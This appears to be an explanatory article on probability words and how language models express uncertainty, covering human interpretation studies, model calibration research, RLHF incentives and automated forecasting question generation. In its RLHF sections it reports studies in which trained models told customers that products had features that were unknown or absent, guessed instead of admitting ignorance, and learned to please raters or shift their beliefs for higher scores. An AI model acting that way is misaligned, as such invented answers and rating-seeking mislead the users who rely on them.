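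"Possible" is the worst of the probability words, and Mosteller and Youtz single it out because it means distinctly different things to different people. Some take it to mean only that the chance is above zero, while others take it to mean something close to even odds. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reports that studies have found meanings from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average describes few readers if most of them are near one end or the other.

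Context also changes the probability people infer from a word. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that speakers soften bad news to be polite, and listeners correct for it. A table that gives each word a fixed meaning can't account for such adjustments.

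### Official scales, and whether readers follow them

American intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have adopted scales like Kent's anyway. The agencies use the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and the IPCC has its own.

| Phrase | Kent's chart | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | not listed | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
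| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | not listed | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", but a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it only "likely". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A reader could easily assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

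In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers follow the ICD 203 scale. They showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability the writers might have meant. One group saw only the words. The other groups could click a link to the official table, hover over the phrase to see its range, or read the range in brackets in the sentence.

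The main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of both. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges would share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
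| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link had little effect because fewer than half of the readers who had it clicked it. Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely".

Results for the IPCC scale are worse. Wintle and colleagues describe a study by David Budescu and colleagues in which only 21% of readers' best estimates fell inside the official range when they saw the words alone. Giving readers a table of the official ranges made no difference, and putting the range in brackets beside the word raised the figure to 30%. Readers put "likely" at 54% on average, although the official range starts at 66%. Some of the misreading may be motivated, since people's readings varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

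A number helps most when it appears beside the probability word. A Canadian intelligence unit tried this between 2004 and 2011, writing phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first because they feared the figures would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the practice.

### What rounding costs, and what words are good for

Even a reader who knows the scale can't tell a 56% forecast from a 79% one, because both become "likely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured the effect of this lost precision using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts into a few categories that matched common verbal expressions, including those that intelligence analysts are supposed to use, and found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

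Rounding all the forecasts in a single category to one number usually worsens the Brier score only slightly, because the expected penalty rises by the square of the gap between each forecast and that number. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 55% and 80%, and a scorer replaces them all with the midpoint, 67.5%. The expected penalty rises by about 0.005 on average and never by more than 0.016. Rounding matters more for rare events. If "almost no chance" stands for 3%, it overstates a 1-in-1,000 risk thirtyfold. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on forecasting mass atrocities, that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. His co-author Barbara Mellers added that rounding discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

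Misunderstanding a probability word can increase the expected penalty far more than rounding does. If Kent's 65% was right, a reader who understood 20% would have added 0.20 to their expected penalty, about forty times the average increase from rounding. Friedman and colleagues also describe a general who still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures when the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the Bay of Pigs invasion plan. He thought that people's misreading of the word "fair" was one of the project's key misunderstandings.

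There is still a reasonable case for using words. People find them easy to produce, and Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners tend to prefer numbers. Some readers struggle with percentages, and a figure like 52% suggests a precision that the forecaster may not have, particularly when it comes from a machine. A forecaster can avoid this by saying "about 50%", since people generally take round numbers as approximate. Mellers accepts that false precision can be a concern, but she and her colleagues found that vagueness did more harm in geopolitical forecasting.

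Words also convey what Teigen (2022) calls "surplus" meanings, which a bare probability doesn't. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when this was "quite uncertain", although a control group gave both phrases the same probability. "Some possibility" draws attention to the chance that the treatment will work, while "quite uncertain" draws attention to the chance that it won't. This is useful for someone giving advice, but it also lets a forecaster push readers towards a decision without changing the forecast.

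### What language models mean by the same words

Language models learn probability words from the writing of people who disagree about what those words mean. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; later published in *npj Complexity*) compared models' readings of 17 expressions with those of 123 people from an earlier survey. The models read each expression in several short passages and gave a probability. GPT-4's readings differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17. The medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 apart for "probable" and "unlikely", but matched for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The older GPT-3.5 was slightly closer to people overall.

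The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a suitable probability word based on data. In one question, they gave it the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and had it choose one of five phrases to describe how likely the next was to be below 99. It did better than chance, but it often chose the same phrase even as the probability rose.

In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while a human reader takes it to mean 65%. The table shows the word's score under each reading.

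| "Likely" read as | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | −0.43 | −1.05 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

If the model is right that the chance is 80%, a reader who takes its wording to mean 65% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1825 instead of 0.16. The difference is modest, but a reader who acts only on chances above 70% would make the wrong decision every time. The ambiguity also lets a forecaster claim to have meant 80% when the event happens and 65% when it doesn't. With a true chance of 80%, the expected penalty would then be about 0.117, which is lower than any single probability stated in advance can achieve.

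The 15-point gap depends on which readers the model is compared with. Wintle's readers put "likely" at 73% to 75% on average, which is close to the model's 80%, while Budescu's readers put it at 54%.

Newer models use the words more consistently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a probability for each of eleven expressions, ten times per model. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. Taken together, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and matched the human averages almost exactly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

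Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. On average, the two numbers differed by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the small models Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and GPT-5.4 nano, they differed by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the 25 these models would have averaged by always answering 50. A scorer who asked one of these small models to turn its own words back into probabilities would get mostly noise.

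Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient may feel too reassured when a model calls side effects "unlikely", because the model assigns the word a higher probability than the patient does. But they asked models what such words mean in isolation, and models may use them differently when describing a forecast.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how AI models put probabilities into words. They simulated forecasts of floods, cancer and other events, each as a list of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value. Nine models then picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and another for how certain the forecast was. The study's calibration score mainly measures whether stronger words went with higher numbers, and the best possible score is 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always chose the same word for the same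 input. The next best model scored 0.78, and most did much worse.

GPT-5.4's probability words differed from the IPCC's ranges and similar reference values by 8 points on average, with almost no bias in either direction. The other models tended to use words that were too strong, which is the opposite of what Petridis and colleagues' warning would predict. It therefore isn't safe to assume that readers of a model's hedges will err in one particular direction.

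All nine models did badly at describing how certain a forecast was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model passed 0.40. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". This looks less damning because even the least certain forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which few people would call "highly uncertain". It also matters little for scoring predictions, because a probability gets the same score whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

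Asking a model for a percentage makes its forecast easy to score, but not necessarily more accurate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three signals of confidence across 80 models: their wording, the percentages they stated, and the probabilities they assigned internally to the text of their answers. The wording was the best calibrated. However, the study scored answers to existing questions rather than forecasts, and it found that good calibration didn't always help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

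### Training models to choose the right words

One approach is to teach a model to hedge as much as its own answers vary. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, a second program finds the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. This share is the model's confidence.
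3. A table drawn from Vogel and colleagues' survey turns the confidence into a phrase. For example, 55–70% becomes "likely" and 70–80% becomes "quite likely".
4. Another model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the rewritten answers.

Confidence is the share of the other answers that agree, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. If seven of the other nine answers agree that Woody Allen directed a film, the confidence is 78%, and the training example says it is "quite likely" that he did.

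Eikema and colleagues measured how closely a model's wording matched its confidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 before training. Asking it to hedge raised this only to 0.58, while training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. A version that predicted a number instead of a phrase scored slightly higher, at 0.81.

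The method trains a model to report how consistent its answers are, which can differ from how likely they are to be right. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it learns to call that answer "certain". Forecasting makes this problem worse. A model that puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% might answer "yes" all ten times, because yes is the better guess, and would then learn to say that a cut is certain.

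Neil Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a model's wording by its effect on a reader's forecasts. They first train the model to write paragraphs that include statements of confidence, such as a 30% chance that a claim is true. They then use reinforcement learning, with a second model standing in for the reader. The second model uses a paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. They score those probabilities against the correct answer, and the first model's reward depends on the score. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues say this equates calibration with usefulness. In tests of a model with 7 billion parameters, the method produced better-calibrated text than training for factual accuracy alone, with similar accuracy.

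This reward addresses both problems. If the right probability is 80% and "likely" makes the reader say 65%, the writer gets a lower reward than for a phrase that makes the reader say 80%. Vagueness isn't rewarded either, because a paragraph that fits every outcome leaves the reader no better informed. The writer also can't choose an easier question, because someone else sets it.

The method's weak point is that the writer learns whichever words work on the model simulating the reader, and people may read those words differently. For example, a writer trained with a typical model from Petridis and colleagues' study could learn to use "possible" for about 50%, which the average person would take to mean 37%. Training with human readers would avoid this, but it would be slow and expensive. Using numbers reduces the risk, since a model and a person are much more likely to agree on what "50%"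 means.

Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 publications since 2022 on how models express uncertainty and found that most used prompting to elicit only numerical confidence. They consider this too narrow because people don't normally express uncertainty in numbers. Eikema and colleagues suggest having the model predict a number and then translate it into words that suit the individual user. A scorer could use the number, and a reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% would see a stronger word for an 80% chance.

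## Why training on human preferences can reward vagueness

Band and colleagues could reward a model for improving its reader's forecasts because they already had the right answers. Most chatbots instead learn how to word their answers through RLHF, in which human raters judge a forecast before anyone can know whether it is right.

Suppose that in January a rater compares two answers about whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. One answer is that it will. The other is that policy will depend on inflation, employment and conditions abroad. The rater picks one, and that choice becomes training data for the reward model. Nobody updates the choice in April, when the outcome is known, so the model isn't penalized for a wrong forecast.

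### What a rater can judge in advance

A reward model gives each answer a score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices that raters made. What happened in March doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

This problem remains even if the rater understands scoring rules. Suppose the rater judges each forecast by its expected Brier penalty. Because the score is proper, the rater expects the lowest penalty from a forecast that matches their own probability, so the model gets the best rating by reporting what the rater believes. If the true chance is 70% and the rater believes 40%, a forecast of 40% gets the best rating, although its true expected penalty is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70%.

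The model can also improve its rating by changing what the rater believes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for advice in general. People who rate advice as soon as they receive it are rating the consequences they expect, and the advice itself shapes those expectations. Training on such ratings favours answers that make people too optimistic. The paper describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

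This could distort forecasts in two opposite ways. A model might learn to make forecasts too vague for a rater to object to, or to express more confidence than the evidence supports.

### Evidence that vagueness pays

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested whether reward models prefer vague answers to specific ones. They made a pair of answers to each of 100 questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o rewrote an ordinary answer to touch on many aspects without detail, then rewrote that vague version to go deeper into the most relevant aspect. The two versions were roughly the same length, so a preference for long answers could not explain the result. To illustrate the difference, the paper uses a question about exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the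 vague one is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

The four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Three commercial models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed widely from people on vagueness. Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem.

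Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to falsify. That would fit the timing problem well, but they did not test it. An answer that covers many aspects may also look more complete. The human majority judgments came from just three of the paper's authors, because the questions needed expert knowledge. These three chose specific answers more often than the reward models did. The study therefore shows that models trained on human choices favour vague answers, but it gives no evidence that people who read closely do.

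Training can also teach a model to be vague by leaving things out, as *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found with image descriptions. One model learned to describe pictures while another scored each description as a whole from 0 to 10. The descriptions soon contained fewer false claims, but they also became much shorter and left out more of what was in the picture, because saying less was the easiest way to get a higher score.

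A third study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured vague wording before and after RLHF. Two small Llama models played a shop assistant who could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. After RLHF, the models' use of weasel words (qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "may help improve results in some cases") rose by 26.8%. On two broader sets of questions, one of them political, the rise was just under 10%.

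These figures are rough. The feedback came from a larger Llama model imitating a human customer, and another language model, o3-mini, identified the weasel words. When people did the same labelling, they barely agreed with one another, although o3-mini matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases.

The same paper found that weasel words were the most common kind of empty or misleading language it measured in answers to political prompts. When asked for political opinions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used weasel words in 36% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 83%. This matters for forecasting because many forecasting questions concern elections and policy. But these were finished commercial models with no earlier versions for comparison, so the high rates can't be attributed to RLHF.

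### Evidence that confidence pays

RLHF changed the AI shopping assistants' confidence far more than their use of weasel words. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on equal numbers of cases in which its table listed the feature a customer wanted as present, unknown or absent. They recorded how often it told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table listed | Said "yes" before RLHF | Said "yes" after RLHF |
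|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, when the assistant said "yes", its table listed the feature as present 73% of the time. After RLHF, this fell to 39%, not much better than the 33% a customer could have assumed without asking.

The middle row is closest to forecasting, because the information needed for an answer is missing and the honest reply is to say so. The share of replies in these cases that admitted the answer was unknown fell from 62.3% before RLHF to 9.7% afterwards. The simulated customers gave their ratings before learning whether they had bought the right thing, so an invented "yes" could earn as high a rating as a true one.

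The model may still have had better information than it gave. Liang and colleagues estimated its internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. However, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's internal probabilities. The percentages that RLHF-trained models stated when asked were often better calibrated than their internal ones.

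Human ratings suggest a small bias against expressions of uncertainty, which reward models then enlarge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined sets of human comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the answers people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers. People preferred plain statements, although the researchers had expected them to favour emphatic ones.

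The reward model trained on this data penalized uncertain answers much more heavily than people did. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers with different openings to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and uncertain openings means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. In the comparisons, people chose uncertain answers only 9% less often than plain ones.

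Readers can't tell from a plain statement that it may be a guess. In a quiz game that Zhou and colleagues ran, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer was worded with uncertainty, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

More recent reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with this warning than without it, but all five scored it lower. When only the correct answer carried the warning, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

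Automatic grading can also reward false confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks on popular leaderboards in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use the same right-or-wrong reward to train models on mathematics and similar subjects. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves, because a wrong answer gets the same reward whether it is confident or cautious.

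Telling models that errors are penalized doesn't seem to stop them from guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, stated the penalty for a wrong answer, and allowed them to decline, which they almost never did. As the penalty grew, their expected score soon fell below what they would have earned by declining every question.

### How training can favour both

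These findings seem to conflict, because a reward that penalizes expressions of doubt should also discourage vague wording. The most likely explanation is that raters and reward models detect explicit doubt much more easily than a lack of content. Readers can see from "I'm not sure" that an answer may be wrong, but "Policy will depend on incoming data" sounds authoritative, and they discover that it is empty only if they ask what it rules out.

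The table applies this to four answers that a chatbot might give in January.

| Answer | Probable rating | What the bank's decision in March can show |
|---|---|---|
| I'm not sure, but I think the bank will cut its rate in March. | Poor, especially from a reward model | Whether the guess was right |
| The bank will cut its rate in March. | Good | Whether the claim was right, but too late to affect the rating |
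| The bank's policy will depend on inflation, employment and conditions abroad. | Good from a reward model, worse from a careful reader | Nothing |
| There is a 30% chance that the bank will cut its rate in March. | Unknown, since none of these studies collected ratings of such an answer | How large a Brier penalty the forecast receives |

Words like "may" and "possibly" are harder to classify. Liang and colleagues counted them as weasel words, and found that weasel words became more common. Zhou and colleagues counted "maybe" as an expression of doubt, and found that reward models score such expressions lower. A qualifier in the middle of a sentence may escape a penalty that "I'm not sure" at the start would receive, but no study here compared the two directly.

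Whether training on preferences leads to vagueness or false confidence probably depends on what the rater can check. The judge of the image descriptions could see the picture and catch false claims, so the model made fewer claims. The customers in the shop couldn't see the table, so the assistant made more. Someone rating a forecast can't yet check it either, which suggests that false confidence is the greater danger when the rater has no strong view of the future. When the rater does have one, as many people do about elections, a vague forecast avoids the risk of contradicting it.

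An answer can also be both confident and vague. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out something needed to answer them, such as which person or place they were about. Models answered these questions 471 times, but stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of those answers. A forecast that "rates will fall" has the same fault if it doesn't specify which rates or by when.

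### What happens with real forecasts

The findings above come from questions about subjects such as research, products, capital cities and school mathematics, not from forecasts with deadlines, so applying them to forecasting is an extrapolation. The closest direct test involved human forecasters. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from the last season of a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters had explained their predictions in writing. Before the outcomes were known, other forecasters who had answered the same questions rated the usefulness of these explanations from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters did not see the probabilities.

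The ratings barely predicted which forecasts would turn out well. Across 5,190 explanations, their correlation with accuracy was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Luck affects every outcome, so no measure could have done very well. But when a language model scored the same explanations by checking for patterns of good and bad reasoning, the correlation was 0.23, so the text contained information that the raters had missed or weighed badly.

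Length misled the raters most. It had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings but −0.03 with accuracy. Extreme confidence had almost no effect on the ratings, even though it was the strongest sign of inaccuracy when Karvetski and colleagues used all the patterns together to predict accuracy. Training a model on these ratings would have taught it to write at length and would have done little to discourage overconfidence.

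The raters, however, tended to give higher ratings to concrete reasoning than to vague reasoning, and concrete reasoning was also associated with better accuracy. These raters were experienced forecasters using a checklist, and people who rate chatbot answers for a living might be less demanding.

Human judgment did better on a second set of forecasts, for questions that settled in summer 2025. Across 42,809 explanations, ratings of helpfulness correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the language model's 0.16. So ratings made before the outcome can contain some information about accuracy, but how much varies by setting. Nobody in either study trained a model on the ratings, so the effect of doing so on a chatbot's forecasts remains untested.

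### Correcting the reward model

One way to reduce these distortions is to retrain the reward model on examples that contradict its bias. For vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They took existing human comparisons in which neither answer was vague.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to make it vague.
3. They paired the vague version with the answer that people had originally chosen, and marked the chosen answer as better.
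4. They trained the reward model further on 1,000 of these new pairs.

The reward models' disagreement with the human majority on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. They chose the vague answer about 30 points less often, and their scores on a general test hardly changed. The method needs no new human ratings. But the vague answer loses in every new pair, so a reward model might also learn to penalize broad answers to questions that call for them. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected models, so they didn't test whether its answers would become more specific.

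Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against doubt without retraining them. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read the same answers with and without an expression of uncertainty. They used the average difference as the direction in that activity that corresponds to hedging, and removed the activity along that direction whenever the model scored an answer. All five models then penalised doubt less, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also preferred hedged answers on questions they would otherwise have got wrong and direct answers on those they got right.

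A developer who wants good forecasts would probably need reward models that penalise vagueness but not doubt. If reward models stop penalising doubt but still reward vagueness, "may" becomes an even safer word to use. If they penalise vagueness without distinguishing it from doubt, they may discourage honest uncertainty too. For example, *ClaimDiff-RL* cut the reward when a description used phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" more than a small number of times. This is reasonable when describing a picture, because the picture usually shows whether a claim is true, but in a forecast the same penalty would push a model towards false certainty. Some developers also give their models written rules against vagueness.

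Another option is to have raters or a language model grade a forecast's reasoning against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) explains that a rubric gives feedback immediately, while real outcomes arrive late and can reward a lucky guess or punish a well-supported forecast. But the grader still doesn't know what will happen, so a rubric helps only if forecasts that meet its criteria tend to be more accurate. The tournament raters also had a checklist, and length still influenced their ratings.

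### Feedback after simulated consequences

*RLHS* addresses the timing problem by postponing the rating. The assistant gives advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and another model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The rater compares the two conversations only after seeing the simulated results. A language model again played the rater during training in these experiments.

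Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on ratings given in hindsight. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
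|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row directly demonstrates the timing problem with real people. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result, although one gave much worse advice.

Hindsight works here because the simulated result doesn't depend on how persuasive the advice was. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant can't influence the simulator's errors. An assistant that invents a feature therefore gains nothing when the simulation shows the customer a television without that feature.

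Forecasting is harder to fix this way. In the shop, the correct answer was usually already in the table, and the simulation only had to reveal it. When a bank hasn't yet made an interest-rate decision, there is no answer to reveal, so the simulator has to make its own forecast, and the model learns to copy it. If the true chance of a cut is 70% but the simulator produces one half the time, even a proper score would teach the model to say 50%. Hindsight simulation can remove the incentive to please the rater, but it can't reward a model for forecasting more accurately than the simulator.

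Asking raters how satisfied they are would also cause problems, even with a perfect simulator. A rater who has just seen the bank leave its rate unchanged may mark down an honest forecast of 70%, so the feedback would have to use a proper scoring rule.

Hindsight is also better suited to correcting false confidence than vagueness. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so those who found the advice too vague to act on saw no consequences from it. A forecast that the bank "may ease policy" has a similar advantage, because it fits a simulated cut and a simulated pause equally well. Using the bank's real decision instead of a simulation wouldn't change this unless the model also had to state a probability.

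## Writing questions that can be settled, and settling them

To score a model against real events, a developer needs many questions with known outcomes. If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than one who says 60%, and it takes more than 300 independent questions to distinguish that gap clearly from luck. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, FutureSearch, used language models to write such questions and later work out the answers.

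One of its questions was whether US Customs and Border Protection would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. This has an event, a threshold, a period and a source, so it looks clear. It could still fail in at least three ways:

- The agency might release November's total so late that no figure exists when the scorer needs one.
- People might disagree about what counts, for example whether to weigh a whole pill or only the fentanyl in it.
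- The agency might publish a total for all drugs and never give a separate figure for fentanyl.

An expert who checked 100 of FutureSearch's questions found three that nobody could fairly settle because data was missing. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. For the other two, the allowed sources never published the figure.

### What resolution criteria must specify

Resolution criteria are the written conditions and sources used to decide whether the answer to a question is yes or no. They have to cover a lot, as FutureSearch's instructions to its question-writing models show.

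Every important term needs a definition. The instructions give the example of a question about whether Putin and Zelensky will "meet", which leaves open whether a video call counts. If a term is too hard to define, the writer can ask about something measurable that usually goes with it. Instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the writer could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. That question is much easier to settle but narrower, since a naval blockade without missiles would count as "no".

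The period needs a first day, a last day and a time zone. Thresholds have to distinguish "more than 50%" from "at least 50%".

The source used to settle a question has to exist by the time the question is scored. A monthly statistical release is usually safe. The instructions warn against questions such as whether a report from Gartner or McKinsey will put global investment in AI above $150 billion, because the firms might not publish that number by the deadline, or at all. Some events, such as the death of the Dalai Lama, don't need a source named in advance because every major newspaper would report them.

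The criteria should also cover what happens if the data never appear. One option is to annul the question, so that it affects nobody's score. Another is to count missing data as "no", but this changes what people are forecasting. Suppose there is a 70% chance that fentanyl seizures reach 800 pounds and, independently, a 90% chance that the agency publishes the figure in time. The honest forecast is 70% under annulment, but 63% if missing data count as "no".

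### A dispute over 32 bitcoins

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events. One of its markets in 2026 was on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell bitcoin in May. Polymarket settled the market as "no" and two investors sued, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), a Turkish news report. They argue that the decision was wrong because Strategy had disclosed in an official filing that it sold 32 bitcoins. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reports an allegation in a lawsuit that Polymarket's process for deciding what is true is open to manipulation.

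These are allegations by people who lost money, but the case shows that an official document doesn't necessarily end an argument about how to settle a question. Criteria for a question about a company's sale should specify, for instance, whether the day of the sale or the day the company discloses it counts.

A wrong answer to a question in a training set can easily go unnoticed because nobody loses money on it, unlike on a betting site, where the losers have a strong reason to find mistakes.

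### From 2,500 seeds to 1,499 questions

FutureSearch wrote its questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025, about events from mid-October to the end of December. Most of the work fell to agents, which here means language models that can search the web and read pages. The process had five steps:

1. The researchers collected 2,500 "seeds", pieces of text to suggest topics. About 2,000 were news articles, and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. Without seeds, the models tended to repeat themselves or suggest topics too broad to settle.
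2. An agent read each seed, researched the subject and proposed up to seven rough questions. In earlier trials without web research, models invented sources and asked about events that could no longer happen, such as a 2025 launch for a space mission already postponed to 2026.
3. A second agent turned each rough question into a full one, with background and resolution criteria. It could move a numerical threshold to make the outcome more uncertain.
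4. Separate agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity and resolvability. It had to get the top rating on all three.
5. A program grouped similar questions, and a language model looked for duplicates within each group.

For the quality check, an agent judged whether more research should lead to a better forecast, which rules out coin tosses. For the ambiguity check, an agent judged whether ten people looking at the same source would broadly agree on the answer, and looked for technicalities that could produce an answer contrary to the spirit of the question. For the resolvability check, an agent had to open the source, find the current value, and judge whether a similar agent would have more than a 95% chance of settling the question later. A fourth agent made a forecast to identify questions whose answers were nearly certain, but there were so few that the researchers kept them.

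The 2,500 seeds produced 14,073 candidate questions, and 1,499 remained after the automated checks and the removal of duplicates. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 questions and accepted 75.2%. They judged 16.8% trivial or uninteresting and 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so the automated checks were evidently less strict than the forecasters.

Many of the questions also had a predictable answer. When a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always "no". A forecaster could do well on these questions just by knowing that large institutions are slow.

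### Three agents and a tiebreaker

In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. Two had identical instructions and the third had a different version. If all three agreed, their answer stood. If not, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The agents had to read the criteria extremely literally, write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, and point out the weakest step in their own reasoning.

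The agents settled 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled five. The three Gemini agents gave differing answers on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When exactly two of them agreed, the tiebreaker gave the same answer as those two 74% of the time.

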